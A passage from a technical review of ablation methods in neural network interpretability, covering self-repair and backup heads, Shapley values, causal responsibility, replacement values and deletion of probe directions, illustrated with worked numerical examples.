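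A few neurons often do much of the compensating. In one test on Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect for over 40% of the tokens examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

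Attention heads can oppose a prediction in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the mechanism of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. The head lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to predict and that has already appeared in the text. For example, given the words "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

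McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. The head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. It therefore usually stops the model from copying words too readily, and self-repair is a by-product. The head lowers Mary's logit when the name movers predict Mary, and lowers it much less when the name movers are removed.

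When the researchers removed the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more and raise its logit.

Such heads may exist because several heads can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the earliest capable head does it and leaves a signal that the job is done, and later heads act only if that signal is missing. As evidence, they found that the backups started copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. The backups also copy names in other kinds of text. However, other heads don't seem to compensate at all for the removal of some heads with basic functions, such as those that look up the previous word, so the idea probably doesn't apply to every head.

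### How much does each mechanism contribute?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts on the same name-completion task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. They removed the ten name-retrieving heads with the largest direct effects, and the margin fell by 0.97 less than those effects implied.

| Source of the repair | Contribution to the margin | Share |
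|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads lower the right name less | 0.32 | 33% |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 | 53% |
| Final normalisation (the remainder) | 0.14 | 14% |

Without the normalisation, the copy-suppression heads account for 39% of the repair, the same share as in GPT-2 small. The match is partly a coincidence, since the newer total includes MLP layers. The middle row also includes MLP layers that oppose the answer less, so not all of it is backup activity.

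Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smaller model Pythia-410M, to 4 bits each. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

Larger models compensated less for removed heads. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where each had lost 0.5 in direct contribution from the removed heads. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, leaving its margin slightly higher than before, while the model with 12 billion restored only about 0.12. This is probably because the smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally lower the right name's score by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so there was much more suppression that could be lifted.

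The larger model still responded when heads were removed. In a separate test, removing heads that contributed 0.85 to its margin lowered the margin by 0.58, or by 0.88 when the most responsive later heads were frozen. Yet without freezing, the net direct contribution of all the later heads rose by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in the larger model, but they haven't tested this. If the same trend holds in vision-language models, stronger self-repair can't be why the larger ones depend less on their strongest head.

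### Does the response switch on, or was it there all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, proposes that the parts that seem to compensate are already responding to the main part in the intact network, and that deleting it only changes what they respond to. The paper argues against the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that these parts wait until something fails. It also argues against the view that self-repair has no single explanation.

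To test this, the paper varies the main part's signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four language models judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, account for just over half of the margin between the two answers. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the experimenter sets it to

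(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

The paper then measures how much a later direction r contributes to the correct answer at each dose. It does so by replacing the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core still under control, and recording how much margin disappears. The proposed law is

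Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

where ownᵣ is the contribution when the core is neutral and γᵣ is a fixed slope. If γᵣ is negative, the direction contributes less as the core's signal grows, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A relay has a positive slope and passes the core's signal on.

For one neuron in the Qwen model, the fitted values on true statements are ownᵣ = −1.78 and γᵣ = −1.16.

| Dose | State of the core | Neuron's contribution on the fitted line |
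|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | −2.94 |
| 0 | neutral | −1.78 |
| −1 | partner's value | −0.62 |

This neuron pushes against the correct answer throughout. When the core becomes neutral, the neuron's push weakens by 1.16. This would count as self-repair in a deletion experiment, even though, on this account, nothing has switched on.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 fit the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the paper tested only directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The test for a fit was also fairly lenient, since it required a slope reliably different from zero but not an exactly straight response.

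Doses left out of the fitting give better evidence on the shape of the response. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range, and a slightly curved line predicted them better. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. These results support a smooth, though not necessarily linear, response over the normal range, which is evidence against parts that stay idle until the core's signal drops below some level.

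The paper repeated the test on name completion in GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven fit the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head. The remaining two heads, both labelled as backups, hardly responded.

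A counterweight in this sense can still support the right answer. The backups in GPT-2 small together contribute 0.57 towards it even in the intact network. Their negative slopes mean that the name movers' signal reduces their contribution, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backups attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it.

### Can one mechanism explain the noise?

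The dose account could explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Replacing either activation with their average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, four times as far from neutral as the partner's value. On the false statement it gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that the deletion was meant to remove. Ordinary deletions therefore give different prompts different doses, and even mean ablation does so when pairs have different midpoints. For one of the two name movers in GPT-2 small, mean ablation put 40% of sentence pairs outside the range in which the law holds.

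The account also found that renormalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in three directions from three models. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%, which comes from deletions. A deletion tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while exchanging one activation for another need not. The paper itself says that normalisation has a real effect in deletion experiments and that researchers should control for it.

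The two views overlap because anti-erasure and copy suppression both involve parts that already oppose a signal and do so less when it disappears, as the dose account predicts. The evidence is too narrow to establish the dose account as the single explanation for self-repair. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, read at one position in the prompt, and the only other test is the one on GPT-2 small. No experiment has yet shown that varying doses explain the noise on ordinary text.

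A completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part until someone removes the main part. A backup that responds smoothly can be detected earlier, because even a small change in the main part's signal changes the backup's contribution. If smooth responses are widespread, researchers could find many backups without removing anything.

### Self-repair in dedicated classifiers

All of these measurements come from generative language models. The true-or-false task is the closest to detection because the model reads a statement and chooses between two answers, but it was run on general-purpose chat models rather than networks trained to classify. Self-repair in dedicated classifiers seems largely unstudied.

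The earlier deletion experiments on the prompt-injection detector and the jet classifier can't show whether other parts compensate, because passive redundancy, self-repair or a mixture of the two could produce either result. In the prompt-injection detector, most of the influential heads are in the last two layers, which leaves few later components that could compensate for their removal.

Some indirect evidence suggests that image classifiers have passive redundancy. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work showing that classifiers with residual connections behave like collections of shallower networks, in which layers often don't depend on one another and so can't compensate when another is deleted.

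Rescaling probably occurs in many transformer classifiers, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. It can preserve a decision if the classifier adds a constant afterwards. Suppose the evidence adds up to 6, the constant is −5 and the threshold is zero. Without rescaling, deleting a part worth 1.2 lowers the score from 1 to −0.2 and flips the decision. If the deletion also causes the normalisation to amplify the remaining evidence by 5%, the score is 4.8 × 1.05 − 5 = 0.04, and the decision stays the same.

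Copy suppression is less likely to carry over in its exact form to a classifier with two outputs, which has no words to copy. But McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression heads may form because they reduce overconfidence, and training usually penalises classifiers for confident mistakes too. A classifier's later layers might therefore learn to counteract strong evidence from earlier ones.

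A researcher could test for compensation by deleting the same part in two runs, one normal and one with every later component and normalisation factor frozen at its original value. The frozen run gives the score that passive redundancy alone would produce, and any difference between the two scores is the net effect of the rest of the network responding to the deletion.

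## How can the importance of a set of parts be measured?

A part's measured importance depends on which other parts are present, and the common measures differ mainly in how those other parts are chosen.

### With everything else, or with nothing else

Let v(S) be a detector's accuracy when the parts in S work normally and a researcher ablates all the others. If N is the set of all parts, the two simplest measures for a part i are

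leave-one-out effect = v(N) − v(N without i)

effect alone = v(i only) − v(no parts)

Removing one cue from the intact nine-cue detector lowers accuracy by 0.10 percentage points (the leave-one-out effect), while a cue used alone raises accuracy 34.1 points above chance (the effect alone). After k removals the accuracy is Φ(√(9 − k)), so each removal lowers accuracy by more than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.10 points, the fifth by 1.0, the eighth by 8.0 and the ninth by 34.1.

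### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

Suppose a detector has to reach some accuracy t, say 95%. A set S is sufficient if v(S) is at least t, and necessary if removing it takes the accuracy below t. Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller set inside it meets the same condition. Without minimality, these definitions exclude very little, since, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, a whole model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

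The nine-cue detector reaches 95.8% with any three cues but only 92.1% with two. For a threshold of 95%, the minimal sufficient sets are therefore the 84 sets of three cues. The detector falls below 95% only when seven cues are removed, so the minimal necessary sets are the 36 sets of seven.

A necessary set must share at least one part with every sufficient set. If it shared none with some sufficient set S, removing it would leave S intact and the detector would still reach the threshold, so the removed set would not be necessary. It follows that if two sufficient sets have no part in common, no single part can be necessary, because it would have to belong to both. A researcher who can find two such sets can establish this with two experiments, whatever the size of the detector.

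The argument assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when parts are added to it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this property monotonicity and give an example of a small network that lacks it. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components that output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The final output is the exclusive-or of all six, which equals x₂ because repeated terms cancel. The first component is therefore sufficient by itself. But removing only the second component leaves one x₁ uncancelled and makes the output wrong, so the second component is necessary even though the first is sufficient without it.

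The same network separates four meanings of a "minimal" circuit.

| Grade | Requirement | Example (components kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the parts breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

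In the second row's circuit, every part is individually necessary, but components 2 and 3 can be removed together because their outputs cancel. A search that deletes one part at a time until no single deletion is possible can stop at such a circuit. If monotonicity holds, one pass through the parts is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit, though not always the smallest one.

The nine-cue detector is monotonic in average accuracy but not on every input. On the close input from the first section, whose cues total 0.5, the cue of 1.2 gives the right answer alone but the wrong one when combined with the cues of −1.1 and −0.6. Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which a set must keep the output nearly unchanged whatever values the other parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. Such a set stays sufficient when a part is added,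 because the addition only removes some of the possible disturbances.

They tested this on four small vision networks. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean replacement passed the stricter test, depending on the network and the replacement. Circuits built with a formal verifier always passed and were about the same size, but each took between 3 and 90 minutes to build, while the others took less than a second. A circuit that passes an ordinary sufficiency test may therefore be sufficient only for the replacement value used in that test.

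### Why not test every set?

A detector with n parts has 2ⁿ sets of parts. That is 512 for nine cues and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Unless something is known about how the parts combine, the result for one set can't be inferred from the results for all the others, so an exhaustive search needs 2ⁿ tests. Even if the detector is known to be monotonic, too many tests can remain. Every set with fewer than half the parts might fail and every set with more than half might pass, but the sets with exactly half would still need testing, and there are about 10⁴² of those for 144 heads. The nine-cue detector needs only ten tests, one for each set size, because its cues are interchangeable.

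The number of small sets is manageable, with 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples among the heads of GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues test sets of up to three parts for necessity, then compute the smallest set that shares at least one part with every necessary set they found. No sufficient set can be smaller than this, and if the search covers large enough sets, the result is the smallest sufficient set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) had already used the same relation to find the smallest group of input features that guarantees a decision.

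The method gives the least information about the most redundant detectors. At a threshold of 95%, the nine-cue detector has no necessary set with fewer than seven members. A search of sets with up to three members would therefore find none, and the lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set would be zero.

The threshold also needs a baseline. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for sufficient circuits in simulations built from maps of real nervous systems. In a walking simulation, it certified a 148-neuron circuit in which three interneurons are each necessary and a fourth improves the match but isn't required. In another simulation, the input and output neurons alone reproduced most of the response, so almost any circuit counted as sufficient, and the search did no better than removing neurons at random. The paper recommends reporting that baseline along with the tolerance and the amount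 of searching.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids choosing one background for the measurement. It adds the parts to an empty detector one at a time and credits each with the accuracy gained when it joins. A part's value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

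In a random ordering of the nine-cue detector's cues, a cue is equally likely to take any position. It adds 34.1 points if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes last. The gains at the nine positions sum to 49.9 points, so their average, which is the cue's Shapley value, is 5.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full detector and the empty one. The nine leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.9 points, and the effects of the nine cues used alone add up to 307.

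The three measures can be compared on the small detectors from earlier sections. All figures are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Part | Leave-one-out | Alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine independent cues | 0.10 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| One of nine copies of a cue | 0 | 34.1 | 3.8 |
| Main part that has a backup | 0 | 34.1 | 17.1 |
| The backup | 0 | 34.1 | 17.1 |
| One of two neurons in an exclusive-or | 50 | 0 | 25 |
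| A cue with zero weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Shapley value is above zero for every part that can affect the decision under some deletion. But it assigns the same value to the main part and its backup, although the backup outputs nothing in the intact network. It also depends heavily on states far from normal operation. More than two thirds of the 5.5 points come from orders in which the cue is added first, to an empty detector.

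Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, computed these values for the 144 attention heads of a multilingual classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Exact values would require 2¹⁴⁴ evaluations, so they sampled random orders and stopped sampling a head once it was very probably not harmful. They also cut each order short when fewer than half the heads remained, to focus on states where most of the network is present. Such a cutoff can change the values greatly. In the nine-cue detector, averaging only over removals that leave at least five cues gives 0.28 points per cue instead of 5.5.

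A negative Shapley value identifies a part that harms performance. For each of 15 languages, Held and Yang removed the heads with negative values, which numbered between four and nine. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. Michel and colleagues' earlier gradient-based score ignores whether a head helps or hurts accuracy. Removing the same number of heads by that score lowered accuracy in Greek by 2.6 points, but it worked as well as Shapley values in Hindi and Chinese.

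### Responsibility for one decision

Averages over many inputs can't show how much a part contributed to one particular verdict. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade the causes of a single outcome by how close each came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would leave the outcome as it is but make it depend on the part. The part's degree of responsibility is

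1/(1 + k)

or zero if the part isn't a cause of the outcome at all.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters for the winner has a responsibility of 1, and in a 1001–0 win, each voter has a responsibility of 1/501.

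The two inputs from the first section illustrate responsibility in a detector when deletions are the only changes allowed. On the easy input, whose total is 9.0, flipping the decision takes seven deletions. Each of the seven largest cues has a responsibility of 1/7, the cue of 0.2 has 1/9, and the cue of −0.4, which opposed the decision, has none. On the close input, the three individually necessary cues have a responsibility of 1. The cues of 0.4 and 0.3 have 1/2, because deleting either one makes the other necessary. A cue's responsibility depends on the margin as well as on the cue's size.

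The result also depends on which changes are allowed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter casts a block of eight votes and another casts a block of three, all for the winner. The voter with eight votes is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. The voter with three has a responsibility of 1/2, because they would become decisive if the other voter split their block 4–4. If blocks couldn't be split, the voter with three votes could never be decisive and would have a responsibility of zero. Likewise, a part may become decisive when a researcher weakens another part, but not when the researcher deletes that other part.

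Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility separates a main part from its backup. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy none, because Billy's rock never hit anything. A backup that outputs nothing in the intact network likewise gets no responsibility. The drawback is that, outside simple additive detectors, finding the smallest k requires another search over sets.

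### Interactions

If E(T) is the loss from ablating a set T, the interaction between two parts a and b is

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

For three parts, the inclusion–exclusion rule gives

I(a, b, c) = E(a, b, c) − E(a, b) − E(a, c) − E(b, c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c)

and for any set T, with |T| members,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) E(A), summed over all non-empty subsets A of T

The interaction I of a single part is its own effect. The values of I for all non-empty subsets of T sum to E(T), so they divide the joint loss exactly.

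The nine cues interact only when their effects are measured in accuracy, where each pair has an interaction of 0.07 points and each triple 0.06. Removing all nine cues lowers the detector's accuracy by 49.9 points. The single effects, the 36 pairs and the 84 triples together account for only 8.6 of those points. Interactions among four or more cues account for the rest, so a study that measured accuracy and stopped at triples would miss most of the redundancy.

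The name movers and backups in GPT-2 small interact in their scores, mainly between the two groups. Within each group, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the joint loss was no larger than the sum of the separate losses (0.28 against 0.30 for the name movers, and 0.30 against 0.37 for the backups). A researcher who tested each group separately would therefore have missed the interaction.

### Removing the main part first

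*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong, Lu and colleagues, turns this into a way of searching for backups. It asks which parts become more important after a known set S has gone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the logits of the intact network. Ablate each candidate part u by itself and record how the logits change. Call this change d(u).
2. Ablate the whole set S and record the new logits.
3. With S still missing, ablate each candidate as well. Call the further change d(u | S).
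4. Score each candidate by size(d(u | S)) − size(d(u)).

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over inputs. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero because it leaves the probabilities the same.

The difference d(u | S) − d(u) equals the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one member of S. With three parts in S, each candidate has seven such interactions, and the procedure obtains their sum without measuring each one. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 283 ablated runs on each input, whereas measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567.

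The paper's proof that the intact network can hide a dormant backup uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the main part is present and 0 when it is not. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant part, both equal to 1 in normal operation. Suppose the logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where z₀ and w are fixed vectors. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Deleting the backup changes nothing, deleting the irrelevant part changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to either activation is zero. The two parts also have the same activation, so any score computed from these three quantities must treat them alike. With q = 0, the bracket equals b. Deleting the backup now removes w from the output, while deleting the irrelevant part still has no effect.

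The test case was again name completion in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and the eight known backups as the heads to find. The AUC measures how well each score ranks the backups above the other heads.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of deleting the head after the name movers have gone | 0.758 |
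| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Half of the eight top-ranked heads are known backups, and six of the eight known backups are in the top 20. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the name movers are removed. The best gradient-based score reached 0.938 when the researchers used the difference between its values in those two states.

The proof covers only scores built from a part's own activation, gradient and deletion effect. Other information from the intact network can still reveal a backup that resembles the main part. Ranking heads by how strongly their output sizes correlate with those of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. The second method requires knowing what name movers do.

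Any large disturbance might make many heads look more important, regardless of which parts were removed. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these control sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage is done.

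The method's main limitation is that the analyst has to supply the first set. An incomplete set is good enough in this case, since one name mover alone gives an AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm. The AUC is 0.92 with one added to the three name movers, and 0.74 with four. In an unfamiliar detector, a suitable first set may be hard to find, because a good backup also hides the main part's importance.

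Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with the repair each head carried out was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other language models, removing the ten highest-scoring heads along with a first set did more damage than removing ten random heads, but a gradient-based score from the intact network did slightly better on average. None of the tests used a dedicated classifier.

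In a purely additive detector, such as the probe on frozen BERT, every part scores zero because removing S never changes what another part adds to the logits. Parts can therefore be extremely redundant and still score zero. The method finds parts that respond to the removal of S, or whose effect depends on that removal, but not parts that merely carry the same evidence as S.

### What should replace the missing part?

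Every measure above depends on the value that replaces an ablated part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers respond as if the input were different or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

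The nine-cue detector shows how large the second effect can be. Replacing four cues with their average still leaves 98.73% accuracy. Copying all four values from another randomly chosen input instead lowers accuracy to 81.5%, because half the time that input belongs to the other class and the four cues then favor the wrong answer. Both methods remove all information that the four cues had about the original input, so the additional 17-point drop is entirely due to spoofing. Even for a single cue, copying lowers accuracy by 0.42 points, compared with 0.10 for averaging.

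Li and Janson propose replacing a part with the constant a* that minimises g(a), the average loss when the part is fixed at a. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss than a*. Resampling draws a at random, independently of the input, so its loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the minimum. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

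In tests on each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small during name completion, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as the mean for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero. At least two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation was therefore spoofing. The optimal constant may still cause some spoofing in later layers, and it has to be fitted again for every set of parts, so searching over many sets takes a lot of compute.

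In other networks the choice of constant matters less. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons from an image classifier that was 80.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to between 47.7% and 48.7% whether they replaced the activations with zero, the mean or each neuron's most common value. It fell to 39.3% when they used activations from images of random pixels. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills in missing words, accuracy was between 48.7% and 52.6% with the three constants and between 16% and 25% with activations from random or machine-generated text. Resampling activations from ordinary inputs would probably reduce accuracy less than using these nonsense inputs did.

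The ranking of parts can stay similar even when a different replacement value changes the size of their effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search for backups with average, resampled and random Gaussian values, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

### Compared with which other parts?

The effect of deleting a set of parts together needs to be compared with the effect of deleting random sets of the same size. Removing four random heads from the classifier of Held and Yang lowered its accuracy in English by 2.6 points, while removing the four with negative Shapley values raised it by 1.0. In 14 of the 15 languages, removing four to nine random heads lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points. These losses are large for at most 6% of the heads, and without the comparison it would have been hard to tell how unusual the selected heads were.

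Comparison with random sets can also show that a ranking is poor. When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons from all layers together by how much information each carried about the class, removing the lowest-ranked neurons did more damage than removing random ones. Neurons in the earlier layer score lower individually even though later neurons depend on them. Matching the random sets to the ranked sets by layer as well as size would separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of depth.

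A set of parts may contribute to the decision even if removing it does no more damage than removing a random set. In the nine-cue detector, removing any four cues does exactly the same damage, and the detector uses all nine. Comparing a set with random ones shows only whether its parts matter more than others.

### Removing a part or retraining without it

All these measures leave the remaining weights unchanged. Training a new detector without the part can lead to the opposite conclusion about its importance. Suppose a detector has two identical copies of a cue, and an L1 penalty has put all the weight on the first. Removing that copy lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 50%. Retraining without it moves the weight to the second copy and accuracy stays at 84.1%, so the first copy is necessary to this detector but not to the task.

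In this example, retraining reveals redundancy that removal does not. Blicharz and Grunwald report a milder case, in which a new probe trained on the stable neurons was 0.4 to 4.7 points more accurate than the original probe with all other neurons set to their average values. The new probe was more accurate because its weights were fitted to the smaller set.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured a much larger gap in convolutional networks that label every position along a genome. Each network contains blocks meant to let it take in a longer stretch of sequence. On simulated genomes, removing these blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a network without them, and the ratio was 16.1 on real genomes.

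The cause was normalisation. The networks rescaled their activations using statistics pooled along the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the entire input. On a simpler artificial task, a network whose convolutions reached only nine positions used this summary to achieve 96.7% accuracy, when nine positions alone would have allowed at most 54.8%. The removed blocks contained some of the normalisation layers, so removing them also damaged the summary. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining layers. When Tian changed the normalisation to use each position separately, removal and retraining gave nearly the same results.

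Retraining without a part is the better way to test whether a future detector needs that part, or whether the same evidence is available elsewhere. It can't show how an existing detector reaches its decisions, because the retrained network may use different evidence.

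## Does deleting a probe's direction delete the information?

A new probe can often read a property, such as whether a statement is true, just as well after researchers delete the direction that the original probe used. Researchers often delete such directions instead of heads or neurons, which seems like a cleaner test because it targets the property itself, however many neurons carry it.

### Removing one direction

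A linear probe scores activations h as w·h + b, so only the component of h along the weight vector w affects the score. If w has length 1, a researcher can delete that component with the projection

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Since w·h′ = w·h − (h·w)(w·w) = 0, the probe now gives every input the same score, b. The network continues from h′, and the researcher measures how much the network's accuracy falls. Researchers usually take a large drop to mean that the network needs the property and a drop near zero to mean that it doesn't.

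*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this test on a behaviour it calls derailing. Deleting one direction at all 80 layers of a language model reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The behaviour depends on this direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether the deletion removed the information behind the behaviour.

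Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither a large drop in accuracy nor a small one is informative unless the deletion has removed the property. Suppose the activations contain a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe is useless, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the network's later layers read the first coordinate, accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If they read the second, accuracy stays the same even though the network depends entirely on y.

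### The refit check

Training a new probe on the edited activations tests whether deleting the first probe's direction removed the information. If it did, the new probe should do no better than chance.

Jiang ran this check on small networks that classify every position in a sequence. There were three tasks:

- **Parity:** the network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
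- **S₃:** each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements has resulted so far.
- **Dyck-2:** the network reads two types of bracket and reports how many are currently open, from 0 to 10.

For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU). All had four layers with 128 activations per position. Jiang used four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture, for a total of 60 networks.

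In the first layer of a Dyck transformer, the original probe was 100% accurate, and so was a new probe trained after the deletion. In the last layer of a Parity Mamba, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it. Across the 60 networks, 58 new probes came within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy. The other two were for Mamba networks trained on Parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. New probes also regained accuracy when Jiang deleted all the directions that a multiclass probe uses (ten for Dyck).

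On Dyck, deleting the single direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but new probes could still read the depth. The drop therefore measures how much the networks rely on one format for the information.

A small drop in accuracy after deleting a probe's direction can have a trivial cause. Researchers often rescale activations to equal variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale then exaggerates activations that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it removed 0.02% of the accuracy above chance. The size of the drop also depends on the layer. Several layers of the small Dyck networks tie for the best probe accuracy, and in Mamba the deletion removed 12–14% at one tied layer and nothing at the next.

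Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern in language models reading mathematics problems in eleven languages. They removed up to ten directions that distinguish the languages' average activations. At the layers they singled out, the accuracy of existing probes fell to 24–36% in three of four models. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7%.

### Why can a new probe succeed?

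A network doesn't need exact copies of a property for information about it to survive the deletion. Suppose two cues each equal the class, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best probe weights them 4 to 1 and is right 86.8% of the time. After deleting that direction, a new probe is right 64.5% of the time.

The information survives because the probe's direction, (4, 1), differs from the line between the two class averages, (1, 1). The probe gives less weight to the noisier cue, so deleting its direction leaves part of the difference between the averages in place. If the noise is a tenth as large, the new probe is right 99.99% of the time, even though the deletion has removed two thirds of the separation between the classes. The accuracies therefore show that the property is still easy to read, but they don't support Jiang's stronger statement that the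 deletion removed no information.

In the nine-cue detector, by contrast, all the cues are equally noisy, so the best probe's direction lies exactly along the line between the averages. Deleting that direction removes all information about the class, even though deleting any one cue hardly matters. A detector can therefore have redundant parts without having redundant directions. Jiang draws a similar contrast in the Dyck transformer, where the four heads in the first layer attend to brackets almost identically. Jiang infers from these attention patterns, rather than from deleting heads, that no single head is necessary for the information they jointly write.

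### Removing directions until probes fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete its direction from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

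A single projection then removes all the collected directions. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to word vectors with male or female associations, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "he" and "she".

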